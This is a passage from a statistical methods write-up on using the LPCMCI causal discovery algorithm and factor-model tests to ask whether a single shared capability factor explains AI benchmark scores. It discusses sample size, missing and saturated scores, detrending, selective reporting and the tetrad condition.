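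Because LPCMCI deletes no edges, it cannot orient any beyond what the time order implies. The collider rule applies only to pairs of nodes with no edge between them, and a complete graph has none. The remaining rules require either a missing edge or a tail placed by an earlier rule, and no earlier rule has placed one. Edges across time steps therefore stay o→, and edges within a step stay o-o.

With eight benchmarks and a maximum lag of two steps, the correct output has 156 distinct edges. Of these, 28 connect scores from the same time step and have circles at both ends. The other 128 connect scores from different time steps, and their arrowheads mean only that later scores do not cause earlier ones, which the analyst already knew from the dates.

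This graph allows a hidden common cause but does not establish one. A model with no hidden factor can produce the same graph if every score directly affects every later score and the scores within a step affect one another in some fixed order. An analyst can build a model without g that matches any table of correlations by putting the variables in order, regressing each on all those before it, and reading the coefficients as direct effects. Matching correlations over time requires many lags, but the match can be arbitrarily close. If the relations are linear and the noise is normally distributed, the models with and without g then produce the same data, so no independence test can tell them apart.

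The complete graph rules out some explanations. If maths and coding benchmarks depended on two unrelated factors, many pairs would have no edge. The graph also rules out the possibility that a few direct effects explain all the correlations without any hidden factors.

Ng, Dong and colleagues (2024) met the same problem in data without a time order. In *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models*, they compared methods for finding hidden variables that cause the measured ones and also affect each other. They left out FCI because, for most of their test structures, even a perfect run would return a complete graph with no orientations. Methods that do recover such structures make stronger assumptions, for example that all relations are linear.

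### Why a momentary hidden cause is different

LPCMCI correctly found X(t) ↔ Y(t) in the earlier example because the hidden cause took a new random value at every step and each series depended on its own past. The result changes if either condition fails.

| Hidden factor | Effect of each score's own past | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| New random value at every step | Affects the current score | ↔ between scores at the same step, → from each score to its next value |
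| New random value at every step | None | o-o between scores at the same step, no edges across steps |
| Carries over between steps | Either | o-o between scores at the same step, o→ at every lag |

LPCMCI can identify a shock that affects several benchmarks at once, such as a change on one date in how an evaluator runs them all, but it cannot identify a capability that persists. Even identifying the shock requires that each benchmark's scores depend partly on their own past values.

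The exception is when the specific parts of the scores also carry over, at exactly the same rate as g. Each score is then φ times its previous value plus something new. Y(t−1) contains all the past information about Y(t), so it separates X(t−1) from Y(t), and LPCMCI returns ↔. This violates faithfulness, because the path through g is open but carries no correlation. An exact match is unlikely, but if the rates are close, the correlation is too small to detect in a short series.

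### How many models the tests need

Holding any finite number of other benchmarks fixed does not fully remove g, so edges remain between every pair. Waldorp and Marsman (2020) prove this in *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model*. With one factor and positive loadings, every partial correlation is positive and the network is fully connected. It becomes empty only in the limit of infinitely many variables, which together reveal the factor exactly. This contradicts an argument that critics in psychology made about networks of symptoms and test items. They claimed that partial correlations discard whatever all the variables share, so data from a single factor should give an empty network.

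van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp (2016), in *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations*, prove that each partial correlation is also weaker than the plain correlation between the same two variables. It never reaches zero, because that would require one of the variables held fixed to correlate perfectly with the factor. Their formula becomes very simple when all loadings are equal. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at r, the partial correlation between two of them with m others held fixed is

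r / (1 + m × r).

For example, loadings of 0.9 give r = 0.81 between two benchmarks. Their partial correlation is 0.81/1.81 = 0.45 with one other benchmark held fixed, and 0.81/3.43 = 0.24 with three. It falls because each additional benchmark held fixed accounts for a little more of the variation in g, the source of the correlation.

We can apply this to a real table by ignoring time and treating each model as an independent case. Fisher's z test, a common test of partial correlation, converts the estimated partial correlation ρ to ½ ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] and multiplies the result by √(n − m − 3), where n is the number of models and m is the number of variables conditioned on. At a significance level of 0.01, the test detects a dependence if the product is above 2.58 or below −2.58.

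A true partial correlation of 0.24 converts to 0.241. For a 50% chance of detection, √(n − 6) × 0.241 must equal 2.58, which requires about 121 models. With 19 models, the product is 0.87 and the chance of detection is about 4%. The table below repeats this calculation for other values of m. The last column uses 39 models, the number in Krakauer's collection, although many of those models lack scores on some benchmarks.

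| Other benchmarks held fixed | Partial correlation | Models for even odds | Chance of detection, 19 models | Chance of detection, 39 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 9 | 97% | over 99% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 33 | 24% | 61% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 70 | 8% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 121 | 4% | 12% |
| 6 | 0.14 | 352 | 2% | 4% |

The test finds a dependence 1% of the time when there is none, so a 2% chance of detecting a real one is close to useless. The algorithm keeps an edge only if every test it runs on that edge finds a dependence, so whether the edge stays depends on the hardest of those tests. Adding benchmarks therefore makes the problem worse unless the analyst also adds models. Someone with 19 models and eight benchmarks would expect to lose most of the edges, although the correct graph has all of them.

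The search does not usually reach the largest sets for every pair. FCI-type methods choose the variables to hold fixed from the pair's neighbours, and each deleted edge leaves fewer neighbours, so some edges survive because there are no more sets to try. The resulting graph is sparse, and its edges depend largely on chance. An analyst could easily mistake it for a discovery about which skills are related.

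### How missing edges become false ↔ edges

A missing edge also affects the orientation of the edges that remain. *How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) studies how such errors spread in the PC algorithm, the predecessor of FCI for data without hidden causes. In one example, X affects Y and Y affects Z, each with a strength of 0.2, so the effect of X on Z is only 0.04. If a test with no variables held fixed misses this effect, the algorithm deletes the edge between X and Z. Because Y was not held fixed in that test, the algorithm then makes Y a collider, which reverses the arrow from Y to Z.

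Unequal loadings can cause the same error. Suppose g drives three benchmarks, A, B and C, with loadings of 0.4, 0.95 and 0.4. A and B correlate at 0.38, as do B and C, but A and C correlate at 0.16. With 100 models and a significance level of 0.01, a test of the plain correlation has a 91% chance of finding each of the two stronger links and a 16% chance of finding the weak one. LPCMCI is then most likely to return A o→ B ←o C instead of the correct triangle of o-o edges.

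The two false arrowheads do no harm here, because B does not cause A or C. But if there were no g, and the skill behind B affected both A and C, the result would be misleading. If B still correlated with each at 0.38, A and C would correlate at 0.14, and the test would miss that link even more often. When it did, LPCMCI would return the same two arrowheads, wrongly ruling out the only causal effects in the data.

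A ↔ edge needs two such errors, and time-ordered data make them likely. Suppose two benchmarks, X and Y, have loadings of 0.9 on a g with persistence 0.9, and their specific parts have persistence 0.6. The correct graph has every edge, with o-o between X(t) and Y(t). The table shows three of the tests LPCMCI might run. It counts 100 time steps as 100 independent cases, which overstates the effective sample size because the data are autocorrelated.

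| Pair | Held fixed | True partial correlation | Chance of detection, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| X(t−2) and X(t) | X(t−1) | 0.05 | 2% |
| X(t−1) and Y(t) | Y(t−1) | 0.15 | 13% |
| X(t) and Y(t) | X(t−1) and Y(t−1) | 0.57 | over 99% |

The errors then follow in order:

1. The test misses the dependence between X(t−2) and X(t), and LPCMCI deletes that edge. X(t−1) is in the separating set, so LPCMCI concludes that X(t−1) causes X(t). In fact only the hidden parts of the score carry over, and the earlier score has no effect on the later one.
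2. The test misses the dependence between X(t−1) and Y(t) when Y(t−1) is fixed. LPCMCI deletes that edge too. X(t) is not in the separating set, so it becomes a collider, and the edge between X(t) and Y(t) gets an arrowhead at X(t).
3. The same happens with the two series swapped, which puts an arrowhead at Y(t). The edge becomes X(t) ↔ Y(t).

The same steps gave the right answer for a momentary hidden cause, but here the lagged dependence is real and too weak to detect. A test would need about 310 time steps to have an even chance of finding it. With the 500 steps that Gerhardus and Runge used in their simulations, it would still miss the dependence about a quarter of the time. Reiser also found LPCMCI least accurate on links between different series at different times.

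The resulting ↔ is correct in this world, since X and Y share a hidden cause and neither affects the other. But it is not evidence for that conclusion, because the world without g, in which every score directly affects every later one, can generate the same data. LPCMCI would wrongly return ↔ just as often there. In a short series, ↔ between two benchmarks mainly indicates that their link within a time step is stronger than their link across time steps.

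Checking the graph for contradictions may not reveal the problem. Faltenbacher and colleagues propose a coherency score, the share of an algorithm's own test results that agree with its final graph. It needs no extra tests and can find errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. On a standard dataset of car specifications, for example, the PC algorithm reported no conflicts, but its score was 0.917, so at least one test was wrong or an assumption failed. But a wrong graph can still score 1, as in their example with X, Y and Z, where it agrees with every test the algorithm ran.

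LPCMCI can also add edges that should not exist. *Directed Brain–Body Graphs Across Timescales*, a 2026 comparison of methods for physiological data, reports that LPCMCI found at least one false edge in 7 of 8 simulated datasets with no causal links. Each test used the 5% level without correction for the number of tests, and about 8% of the possible edges appeared. A graph estimated from a small table of real data may therefore contain edges that arose by chance and lack most of the true ones.

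### Comparing the graph with a simulated one-factor world

When one factor drives every benchmark, a small sample can produce many different graphs, so it is useful to compare the graph from the real benchmark scores with the graphs that a one-factor world would typically produce.

1. Fit a one-factor model to the real scores, and estimate the loadings, the sizes of the specific parts, and the persistence of both g and the specific parts.
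2. Use the fitted model to generate an artificial table with the same benchmarks, models and time steps. Delete the cells that are empty in the real table.
3. Run LPCMCI on the artificial table with the same maximum lag, significance level, independence test and number of preliminary rounds as on the real one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times. Record the number of edges, the number of ↔ edges, and how often each particular edge and collider appears.
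5. Find where the real graph falls in this distribution.

Suppose the real graph has five ↔ edges. If 30% of the artificial tables produce five or more such edges, the five edges are no evidence against a single factor. If only 1% do, something in the real data probably differs from the fitted model. An analyst who looks at many features of the graph will find some unusual ones by chance, so it is best to choose the features before looking at the real graph.

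The empty cells need to match because they reduce the number of models available for each test and because developers may leave out particular scores for a reason. The correct output also depends heavily on the persistence values, which are hard to estimate well from a short series. In the example with X and Y, raising the persistence of the specific parts from 0.6 to 0.9 would make ↔ the correct output. It is therefore worth repeating the simulation over a range of plausible values and treating a result as evidence only if it holds for all of them.

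*Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) uses a related check. It compares its method's output with random graphs that have the same number of edges, and counts how often a random graph is at least as close to the true graph. This negative control guards against methods that look accurate only because they return very sparse or very dense graphs. However, it requires a known true graph, and a random graph would be too easy to beat for benchmark scores because it has no shared factor.

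Fesanghary uses a null model that is better suited to benchmark data. His method estimates the shared factors and leaves their contribution to the data unchanged. It then shifts the remainder of each series in time by a different random amount, wrapping the end around to the beginning. This breaks any direct link between series at the same time step but preserves each series' own persistence. After 200 such shuffles, the method keeps an edge only if its score is higher than the largest score in at least 95% of them. A benchmark analyst could use this design, which does not require normally distributed noise. It would be harder to apply to a table with many gaps, and Fesanghary warns that large changes in volatility can invalidate the shuffling.

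The simulation should also include an alternative causal structure, such as one with two factors or with direct effects between a few skills. If LPCMCI returns similar graphs for the alternative and the one-factor structure at the available sample size, running it on the real scores cannot help decide between them.

### What would count against a single factor

With enough data, a single factor cannot produce some patterns, whatever the loadings. These patterns are easiest to see in correlations between benchmarks for independent models, without lags.

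If a single factor explains all the correlations, the correlation between any two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Multiplying the three correlations among any three benchmarks then gives the square of the product of their loadings, which cannot be negative. So a single factor cannot explain the correlations if A correlates positively with both B and C, but B and C correlate negatively with each other.

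When one factor drives every benchmark, the partial correlation between two benchmarks cannot be stronger than their plain correlation, according to a proof by van Bork and colleagues. If the loadings are positive, the partial correlation also cannot be negative.

**A partial correlation of zero between benchmarks that clearly correlate** would suggest that the benchmarks held fixed account for the whole link. But failing to detect a dependence is not enough, because small one-factor samples usually produce the same result, as the table above shows. The estimate has to be precise enough to exclude the value that the one-factor model predicts. For example, with equal correlations of 0.81 and three benchmarks held fixed, a confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.1 would count against one factor, but an interval from −0.2 to 0.5 would not.

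**A well-supported collider.** Suppose a maths benchmark and a writing benchmark are uncorrelated, but both correlate with a benchmark of mathematical explanations. Two separate skills that both affect scores on the third benchmark would explain this. A single factor would not, because two benchmarks that load on it must correlate with each other.

*Latent Variable Models and Networks* (2021) develops a formal test from the relation between plain and partial correlations. It identifies three predictions that differ between a one-factor model and a sparse network of direct effects, and compares how likely the data are under each model.

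These rules do not directly apply to lagged scores, because they assume that the specific parts are independent. In the example with X and Y, the specific part of X persists, so X(t−1) and X(t) share more than g. The partial correlation between X(t−1) and Y(t), with X(t) and Y(t−1) held fixed, is −0.28, even though a single factor drives both benchmarks and all the loadings are positive. A negative value across time steps is evidence against a single factor only if it is unusual in the one-factor simulation.

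## Turning model releases into a time series, and which assumptions fail

No published study appears to have run LPCMCI on AI benchmark scores. The closest work is by Jin and colleagues, who inferred causal links among leaderboard scores but treated the models as a cross-section, with no time order. Researchers have mostly applied LPCMCI to measurements taken at fixed intervals, such as daily river flows. *Mapping the causal structure of price formation in Texas's transitioning electricity market* (2026) applies it to market data, with power plant and transmission outages among the possible hidden causes. Model releases don't come at fixed intervals, so an analyst has to construct the time series, and how they do so determines what an edge in the graph would mean.

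### What counts as a time step

Krakauer's table covers 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. An analyst could turn it into a time series in several ways.

| Series | What a lag of one step means | Time steps in Krakauer's data |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's releases | that developer's previous model | at most 11 (Anthropic) |
| All releases in date order | the previous model from any developer | 39, or 19 with scores on all five core benchmarks |
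| Monthly averages | the previous calendar month | 83, at least 44 of them without a release |
| Running best score | the record one month earlier | 83, but each record takes only 7 to 10 different values |

All of these are far shorter than the 500 steps in the simulations by Gerhardus and Runge and by Reiser. At one step a month, 500 steps would take almost 42 years.

A lag is easiest to interpret causally within a single developer's releases, because developers reuse data, code and methods from one model in the next. But most developers sell models of several sizes, and a small one often follows a large one. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares 34 models from ten developers on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It calculates how far each model's GPQA score is above or below the value predicted from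 its coding score. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below, and its Opus 4.6 was 3.5 points above. Amin interprets this as a temporary shift towards coding, followed by a recovery. But Sonnet and Opus are also separate product lines, and in a series that mixes them, the alternation between the two would look like an effect of one release on the next.

Ordering all releases by date gives more time steps, but a lag then has little causal meaning. If Google releases a model on Tuesday and Anthropic releases one on Thursday, the Google model's maths score comes one step before the Anthropic model's coding score but cannot have affected it. LPCMCI would still test that link, and steady progress across the industry would make the two scores statistically dependent.

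Averaging scores by month gives evenly spaced time steps, but most months in Krakauer's data contain no models, and an average over one model is noisier than an average over four. Influences that act within a month also fall within a single time step. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) warn in *One Thing Leads to Another* that apparent same-step effects are often a sign of sampling too slowly. LPCMCI can't use time order to orient edges between variables in the same step.

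The running best score changes only when a new model beats the record, so it is highly persistent by construction. The records on two benchmarks may also belong to different models, in which case a link between the records does not describe the skills of any one model.

LPCMCI assumes that the relation at lag one is always the same. Uneven gaps between releases violate this assumption even when the underlying process never changes. If general capability had a persistence of 0.9 per month, its values at two successive releases would correlate at 0.9 after a one-month gap but at 0.53 after a six-month gap.

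Treating each configuration of a model as a separate step would not solve the shortage of data, because configurations of the same model share a release date and nearly everything else that determines their scores. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot with 548 configurations, where one model can appear several times with different reasoning settings. An analyst who mixes settings could also mistake a change of setting for a change in capability. In Amin's data, giving GPT-5.4 more computation when it answered raised its GPQA score by 7.8 points relative to the value predicted from its coding score.

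### Missing scores, ceilings and transformations

Krakauer reports that 42% of the cells in his table have a score, although the 246 scores he counts are 45% of the 546 cells. Coverage ranges from 77% for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to 10% for IFEval. The gaps are not random, because early models have no scores on benchmarks that did not yet exist, and developers rarely report scores on older benchmarks such as HellaSwag for recent models.

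Missing scores are a bigger problem when the analysis uses lags. To test whether maths and coding are related at one step, with both previous scores held fixed, an analyst needs four scores from two consecutive models. If each score independently had a 45% chance of being present, all four would be present for only 4% of consecutive pairs, or one or two of the 38 pairs in Krakauer's table. The analyst could keep only the models with complete scores, but then "the previous model" means the previous complete one, and more time passes between one model and the next.

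Filling in missing scores requires assumptions that affect the result. In one simulation, Yi and colleagues deleted 10% to 50% of the values at random and replaced each with the last recorded value. With benchmark scores, this would copy one model's result to a later model and exaggerate how much scores persist between releases. Predicting a missing score from the model's other scores may be more accurate, but such predictions usually rely on a shared factor, so that factor would look stronger in the completed table than in the real scores.

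Percentage scores also flatten out near 0 and 100. A common remedy is the logit, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the share of questions a model answers correctly. It stretches both ends of the scale, so a rise from 50% to 55% counts as 0.20 and one from 90% to 95% as 0.75. If a score follows an S-shaped logistic curve over time, its logit follows a straight line, which suits tests based on partial correlation. The transformation can change the results considerably. In Zhu's data, it raises the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 91.8%.

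The logit also magnifies noise near the ceiling. On a benchmark with 200 questions, the standard error of the logit is 0.14 for a model that scores 50% and 0.32 for one that scores 95%. Scores on some benchmarks level off below 100%, for example because some official answers are wrong. Krakauer estimates limits of 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond. These estimates are rough, since the same method gives an impossible limit of 104% for the coding benchmark HumanEval.

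Once the best models reach a benchmark's ceiling, no transformation of the scores can recover the differences between them. The five best coding models in Amin's data were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but spread over 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond. Zhu cites a survey in which nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, meaning they no longer separated the best models. Replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one starts a new series, and joining the two requires a rule for converting scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks in an attempt to capture a single capability factor. Joining series with an index like this assumes the shared factor that LPCMCI was supposed to look for.

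Runtime also limits the number of benchmarks. *Temporal Latent Variable Structural Causal Model for Causal Discovery under External Interferences* (2025) reports that LPCMCI took more than a month to run with over 25 variables. In the same experiments, more time steps improved its accuracy only slightly, and hardly at all beyond 1,000.

### Whether the causal relations stay the same

LPCMCI assumes causal stationarity, which means that the causal relationships between variables stay the same over time. Ordinary statistical stationarity requires a series to keep the same mean and variance. Butler and colleagues give the example of a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. That rule never changes, so the series is causally stationary even though its variance keeps growing. Rising benchmark scores therefore do not in themselves violate causal stationarity, but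 a change in how capabilities produce scores does.

Such a change is plausible because developers have changed how they build models. Krakauer divided the timeline into four periods and calculated the first principal component (PC1) separately for each, using MMLU, HumanEval and the maths benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. Only 22 models had scores on all four benchmarks.

| Period | Main development, according to Krakauer | Models | Mean correlation | PC1's share of variance |
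|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 to Feb 2023 | scaling laws and early training on human feedback | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| Mar 2023 to Mar 2024 | very large models | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| Apr to Sep 2024 | competition among many developers | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| Sep 2024 to 2025 | step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer calls this the rise and fall of G, his name for PC1. He argues that developers first followed the same recipe and then began to specialise. In his analysis with GPQA Diamond as a fifth benchmark, PC1's share of the variance fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third. Each of those two periods had seven models.

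Chance could produce most of this pattern. With four models, a 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.43 runs from about −0.90 to 0.98. Krakauer also shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models to see how large PC1 would be if the scores were unrelated. With seven models, PC1's share of the variance reached 64% in one shuffle out of 20, and with four models it would do so more often. The 64% in the last period is therefore compatible with either a strong shared factor or none. A fall from 0.90 to 0.73 in a single correlation would also not be unusual when the two values come from eight and seven models.

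Krakauer sees a hint of a second factor in the last period, though he adds that four models are too few to confirm it. The hint comes from the second component's eigenvalue, which measures its variance relative to that of a single benchmark. Krakauer reports 1.88, and a common rule of thumb counts a component as a factor if its eigenvalue exceeds 1. That figure is too high, because the eigenvalues of four benchmarks add up to 4 and the first component (PC1) accounts for 64% of the total, which leaves 1.44 for the rest. Krakauer appears to have omitted a sample-size correction, which would reduce 1.88 to 1.41. The same correction reduces the first period's second eigenvalue from 1.24 to 0.83, below the threshold.

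Restricted range is another explanation. Correlations fall when the models in a sample become more alike in general capability, even if capability affects every score as before. Suppose four benchmarks all have loadings of 0.9, so each pair correlates at 0.81 and PC1 accounts for 86% of the variance. If the standard deviation of general capability then halves while the benchmark-specific parts stay the same, the correlations fall to 0.52 and PC1's share falls to 64%. Periods of a few months probably include a narrower range of models than the whole timeline. Epoch AI gives the example of Fiction.liveBench, which covers only models since December 2024, a window narrow enough that benchmarks might rank some of them differently.

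Saturation has a similar effect. MMLU and GSM8K scores differ less among recent models than among earlier ones, so noise makes up a larger share of the remaining differences.

Krakauer also added the models one at a time in order of release and recalculated PC1 after each. PC1's share of the variance across the four benchmarks stayed above 90%, peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. He then ran a change-point test, which keeps a running total of each value's deviation from the average and finds where that total is furthest from zero. PC1's share changed significantly in early 2024 (p = 0.004), as did the ratio of PC1 to the second component (p < 0.001), when compared with 10,000 random reorderings. Krakauer cautions that successive values share all but one of their models, and that the reordering does not distinguish a gradual trend from a structural change. The overlap makes neighbouring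 values similar even if nothing changes, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

The weights that define PC1 could also change, so that "general capability" would refer to a different mix of skills. Krakauer measured this as the angle between successive versions of PC1. With four benchmarks, the angle never exceeded 0.57 degrees. With five, it was usually between 1 and 3 degrees but reached 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 was added. Even that rotation is small, although Krakauer calls it his most consequential result. The cosine between the old and new weights is 0.994, so the two versions of PC1 rank most models almost identically. Krakauer also removed each of the 19 models in turn from the full set. Removing DeepSeek V3 rotated PC1 by 5.6 degrees and removing GPT-4 rotated it by 3.4 degrees, so a single unusual model in a small sample could explain the result.

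Causal relations may also differ between developers. Amin estimates that each extra point on SWE-bench Verified goes with 1.15 extra points on GPQA Diamond for Google's models but only 0.23 for DeepSeek's. Over four releases, DeepSeek's models also went from 11.2 points above the predicted GPQA score to 4.7 points below it. These estimates come from a handful of models per developer and may be largely noise. If the differences are real, pooling all developers in one series violates the assumption that the same causal relations hold at every step.

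*Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour* (Howard and Kunze, 2023) tested ten causal discovery methods on data with a similar combination of changing relations and few informative events. Drivers differ in how and how fast they react to the car in front, and a short recording may contain only one clear reaction. Howard and Kunze concluded that such methods struggle under these conditions. A series of model releases may likewise contain only a few occasions when a developer responded to a weak score.

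### Shared trends and detrending

Two series that both rise or fall over time will correlate even if nothing else connects them. The statistician Udny Yule gave an example in 1926. Between 1866 and 1911, the death rate in England and Wales and the share of marriages held in the Church of England correlated at about 0.95, because both were declining.

For benchmark scores, we can calculate how much of a correlation comes from a shared linear trend. If release date explains a share R_a of the variance in one benchmark and R_b in another, and both scores rise over time, then

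raw correlation = √(R_a × R_b) + √[(1 − R_a) × (1 − R_b)] × correlation after detrending.

In Krakauer's data, release date explains 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores. The trends alone would give these two benchmarks a correlation of √(0.47 × 0.72) = 0.58, even if deviations from those trends were unrelated.

Krakauer removed the trend by regressing each benchmark on release date and keeping the residuals, which measure how much better or worse each model did than expected for its date. Across 19 models, all ten pairwise correlations among the five benchmarks stayed positive. He reports that the mean correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71 and PC1's share from 90% to 77%. The 0.82 seems to come from a different set of eight benchmarks, because a PC1 share of 90% with nearly equal weights implies a mean of about 0.87 for these five, so the mean correlation probably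 fell by more than he reports. With either starting figure, the benchmarks share much more than a linear trend over time.

Zhu made the same adjustment with 96 configurations and 12 benchmarks. The first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, leaving 89, the share fell by 24.1 points. The size of the date effect is quite uncertain, even with several times as many rows as Krakauer had.

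Detrending may also remove part of g itself. Later models do better partly because developers have more computing power, better data and better training methods, all of which a general capability factor would reflect. Zhu notes that the part of the scores that tracks release date contains real progress. Suppose that g is the only thing two benchmarks share, that both load 0.9 on it, and that release date explains half its variance. Detrending would then lower their correlation from 0.81 to 0.68, even though g remains their only common cause. A fall like the one Krakauer found is therefore not evidence against a shared factor.

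Another option is to analyse the change from each model to the next, which removes a steady trend but increases the noise. If g has a persistence of 0.9 and the specific parts are independent from one step to the next, the correlation between changes in the two scores is only 0.30.

### Ways in which faithfulness fails

Two scores in a benchmark table can look independent even when they share a common cause, so an analyst needs to check for several known ways this can happen.

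Krakauer's table includes both MATH and MATH-500, a subset of 500 MATH problems. If an analyst holds the MATH score fixed, the remaining variation in the MATH-500 score is mostly noise, so LPCMCI will tend to delete the edges between MATH-500 and the other benchmarks. Holding MATH-500 fixed has much the same effect on MATH, so which edges remain depends mainly on noise. Composite scores cause an even clearer failure, because an average and all but one of its components determine the remaining component exactly. Holding them fixed makes that component appear independent of its own causes.

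**Ceiling effects.** If every recent model scores close to the maximum on a benchmark, the score is almost constant, and a constant is statistically independent of every other variable. LPCMCI would delete the benchmark's edges, even though a less capable model would still score lower.

Developers have limited computing power and staff, so work on one skill may leave less for another. Suppose two benchmarks each have a loading of 0.6 on general capability, g, and loadings of +0.6 and −0.6 on how developers divide training effort. Their correlation is then 0.6² − 0.6² = 0, because the effects of the two hidden common causes cancel. In a small sample, even partial cancellation is enough to hide the link. Cancellation is most likely among one developer's models over a short period, when general capability varies little.

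If a single shared factor, g, explains the correlations among benchmarks, the partial correlation between any two shrinks as the analyst holds more of the others fixed, because together they measure g well. With 12 held fixed and pairwise correlations of 0.81, a 50% chance of detecting the partial correlation requires nearly 1,200 models. Adding lagged scores makes detection even harder when g persists from one release to the next, because past scores also measure g.

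### Selective release and reporting

Developers decide which models to release and which scores to publish partly based on how well the models do. This violates LPCMCI's assumption that there is no selection. FCI has orientation rules for selection variables, but Gerhardus and Runge leave them out of LPCMCI and suggest that future work could relax the assumption. Reiser warns that selection can invalidate the results.

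Selection can weaken real correlations as well as create false ones. Suppose a developer trains many models whose maths and coding scores correlate at 0.81, and releases only those whose average on the two is in the top half. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the correlation among the released models is 0.55, even though their scores have the same causes as those of all the trained models.

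Selection can also link scores from different steps of a time series. A developer may release a new model only if it beats the previous one on an important benchmark. The earlier score then affects which later models appear in the data, so the earlier and later scores are related even if the earlier model had no influence on how the developer built the later one. An analyst could easily mistake this relationship for an effect of one generation on the next.

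Selective reporting adds to the problem. Epoch AI points out that the announcement of Gemini 3 listed 19 benchmarks on which it was the best available model. Krakauer took most of his scores from developers' own reports, and Amin notes that independent checks often arrive weeks or months after a release. If developers leave out poor results, the missing cells are mostly low scores.

An independent evaluator can reduce this bias by running every model on the same tests. Zhu's data come from Artificial Analysis, which does this, but only 103 of its 548 configurations had scores on all three of the least-used economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work. An outside evaluator also cannot test models that developers never release.

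### Possible repairs

An analyst who suspects that causal relations changed over time could estimate a separate graph for each period. *Reconstructing regime-dependent causal relationships from observational time series* (2020) describes a method that also finds the periods. It first assigns time steps to periods at random, then alternates between estimating each period's graph with PCMCI and improving the assignments. The method requires stationarity within each period, no effects within a time step and no hidden common causes. The paper says that another causal discovery method could replace PCMCI. However, LPCMCI's circle marks would make it harder to predict each series from its causes, which the method must do to reassign the steps. Each period would also need hundreds of steps, and Krakauer's periods have three to eight models each.

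J-PCMCI+, a 2023 method from Runge's research group, combines several datasets that share the same causal relations. It allows for hidden common causes of two types: those that stay constant over time within a dataset, and those that affect all datasets in the same way at each time. If each developer is a dataset, a developer's lasting advantages fit the first type, and an advance that every developer adopts at once fits the second. General capability fits neither, because it differs between developers and changes over time. The method would also need long series from several developers covering the same dates, and no developer in Krakauer's or Amin's data has more than 11 models.

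Fesanghary's method, LUCID, checks whether hidden causes affect many variables or only a few, then applies a different correction in each case. It first removes each series' dependence on the previous step. It then calculates the share of the remaining variance that the two largest components capture, and compares this share with a threshold of

2.6 × (1 + √(d/(T − 1)))² / d,

where d is the number of variables and T is the number of time steps. With Krakauer's five benchmarks and 19 models, the threshold is 1.21. A share cannot exceed 1, so the method would treat the hidden causes as local even if a single factor drove every score. Fesanghary also designed it to remove the influence of hidden factors and recover direct effects, not to describe the factors themselves.

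A single training run is a more promising source of long series, because developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as it trains. An analyst could test 500 evenly spaced checkpoints on the same benchmarks. The series would have no missing scores and wouldn't depend on which models developers chose to release. Each benchmark would need questions that early checkpoints sometimes get right and late ones sometimes get wrong. All the scores would still rise together as training proceeds, and causal relations may change when the developer alters the training data or begins reinforcement learning.

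With dozens of training runs that differ only in their random starting point, an analyst could remove the trend by subtracting the average curve, then study how each run deviates from it. A lag would then represent a fixed amount of training instead of one model generation, so a shared factor found within runs might not be the one that separates GPT-4 from Llama 2. Developers could also change the training data partway through some runs and measure the effects directly, which would be stronger evidence than any causal graph inferred from scores.

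### Checklist before running LPCMCI on benchmark scores

1. State what a lag of one step means, and name a way in which a score, or the skill behind it, could affect the next step. If there is none, use methods for data without a time order.
2. Decide which developers, model sizes, reasoning settings and score sources to include before looking at the correlations.
3. Count the time windows that have every score a test needs, not the number of models. With fewer than about 300, weak links across time steps will usually go undetected.
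4. Remove duplicate benchmarks, subsets and composite scores.
5. Check how far the best models are from each benchmark's ceiling, and compare results from raw scores, logits and ranks.
6. Run the analysis with and without a correction for release date. If an edge appears in only one version, do not rely on it.
7. Compare early and late models over a similar range of scores, and report confidence intervals for any difference.
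8. Record which scores are missing and who produced the others. Repeat the analysis with independently measured scores only.
9. Compare the result with graphs from a simulated one-factor world that has the same gaps, trend and release rule.

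## Testing for a shared factor with correlations and factor models

LPCMCI uses each correlation only to decide whether two variables are dependent. If one factor drives every benchmark, all the scores are dependent, so those decisions reveal little. The sizes of the correlations are more informative, because a single factor can produce only certain combinations of sizes. Psychologists have tested for these combinations since Spearman's time. Their methods treat each AI model as a separate case and don't require the data to be ordered in time.

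### The tetrad condition

In the one-factor model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Take any four benchmarks with loadings λ1 to λ4, and write r12 for the correlation between the first and the second. The four benchmarks can form two pairs in three ways. For each way, we multiply the two correlations:

r12 × r34 = (λ1 × λ2) × (λ3 × λ4)

r13 × r24 = (λ1 × λ3) × (λ2 × λ4)

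r14 × r23 = (λ1 × λ4) × (λ2 × λ3)

Every line contains the same four loadings, so the three products are equal. This is Spearman's tetrad condition, and an analyst can check it without measuring g or estimating any loading.

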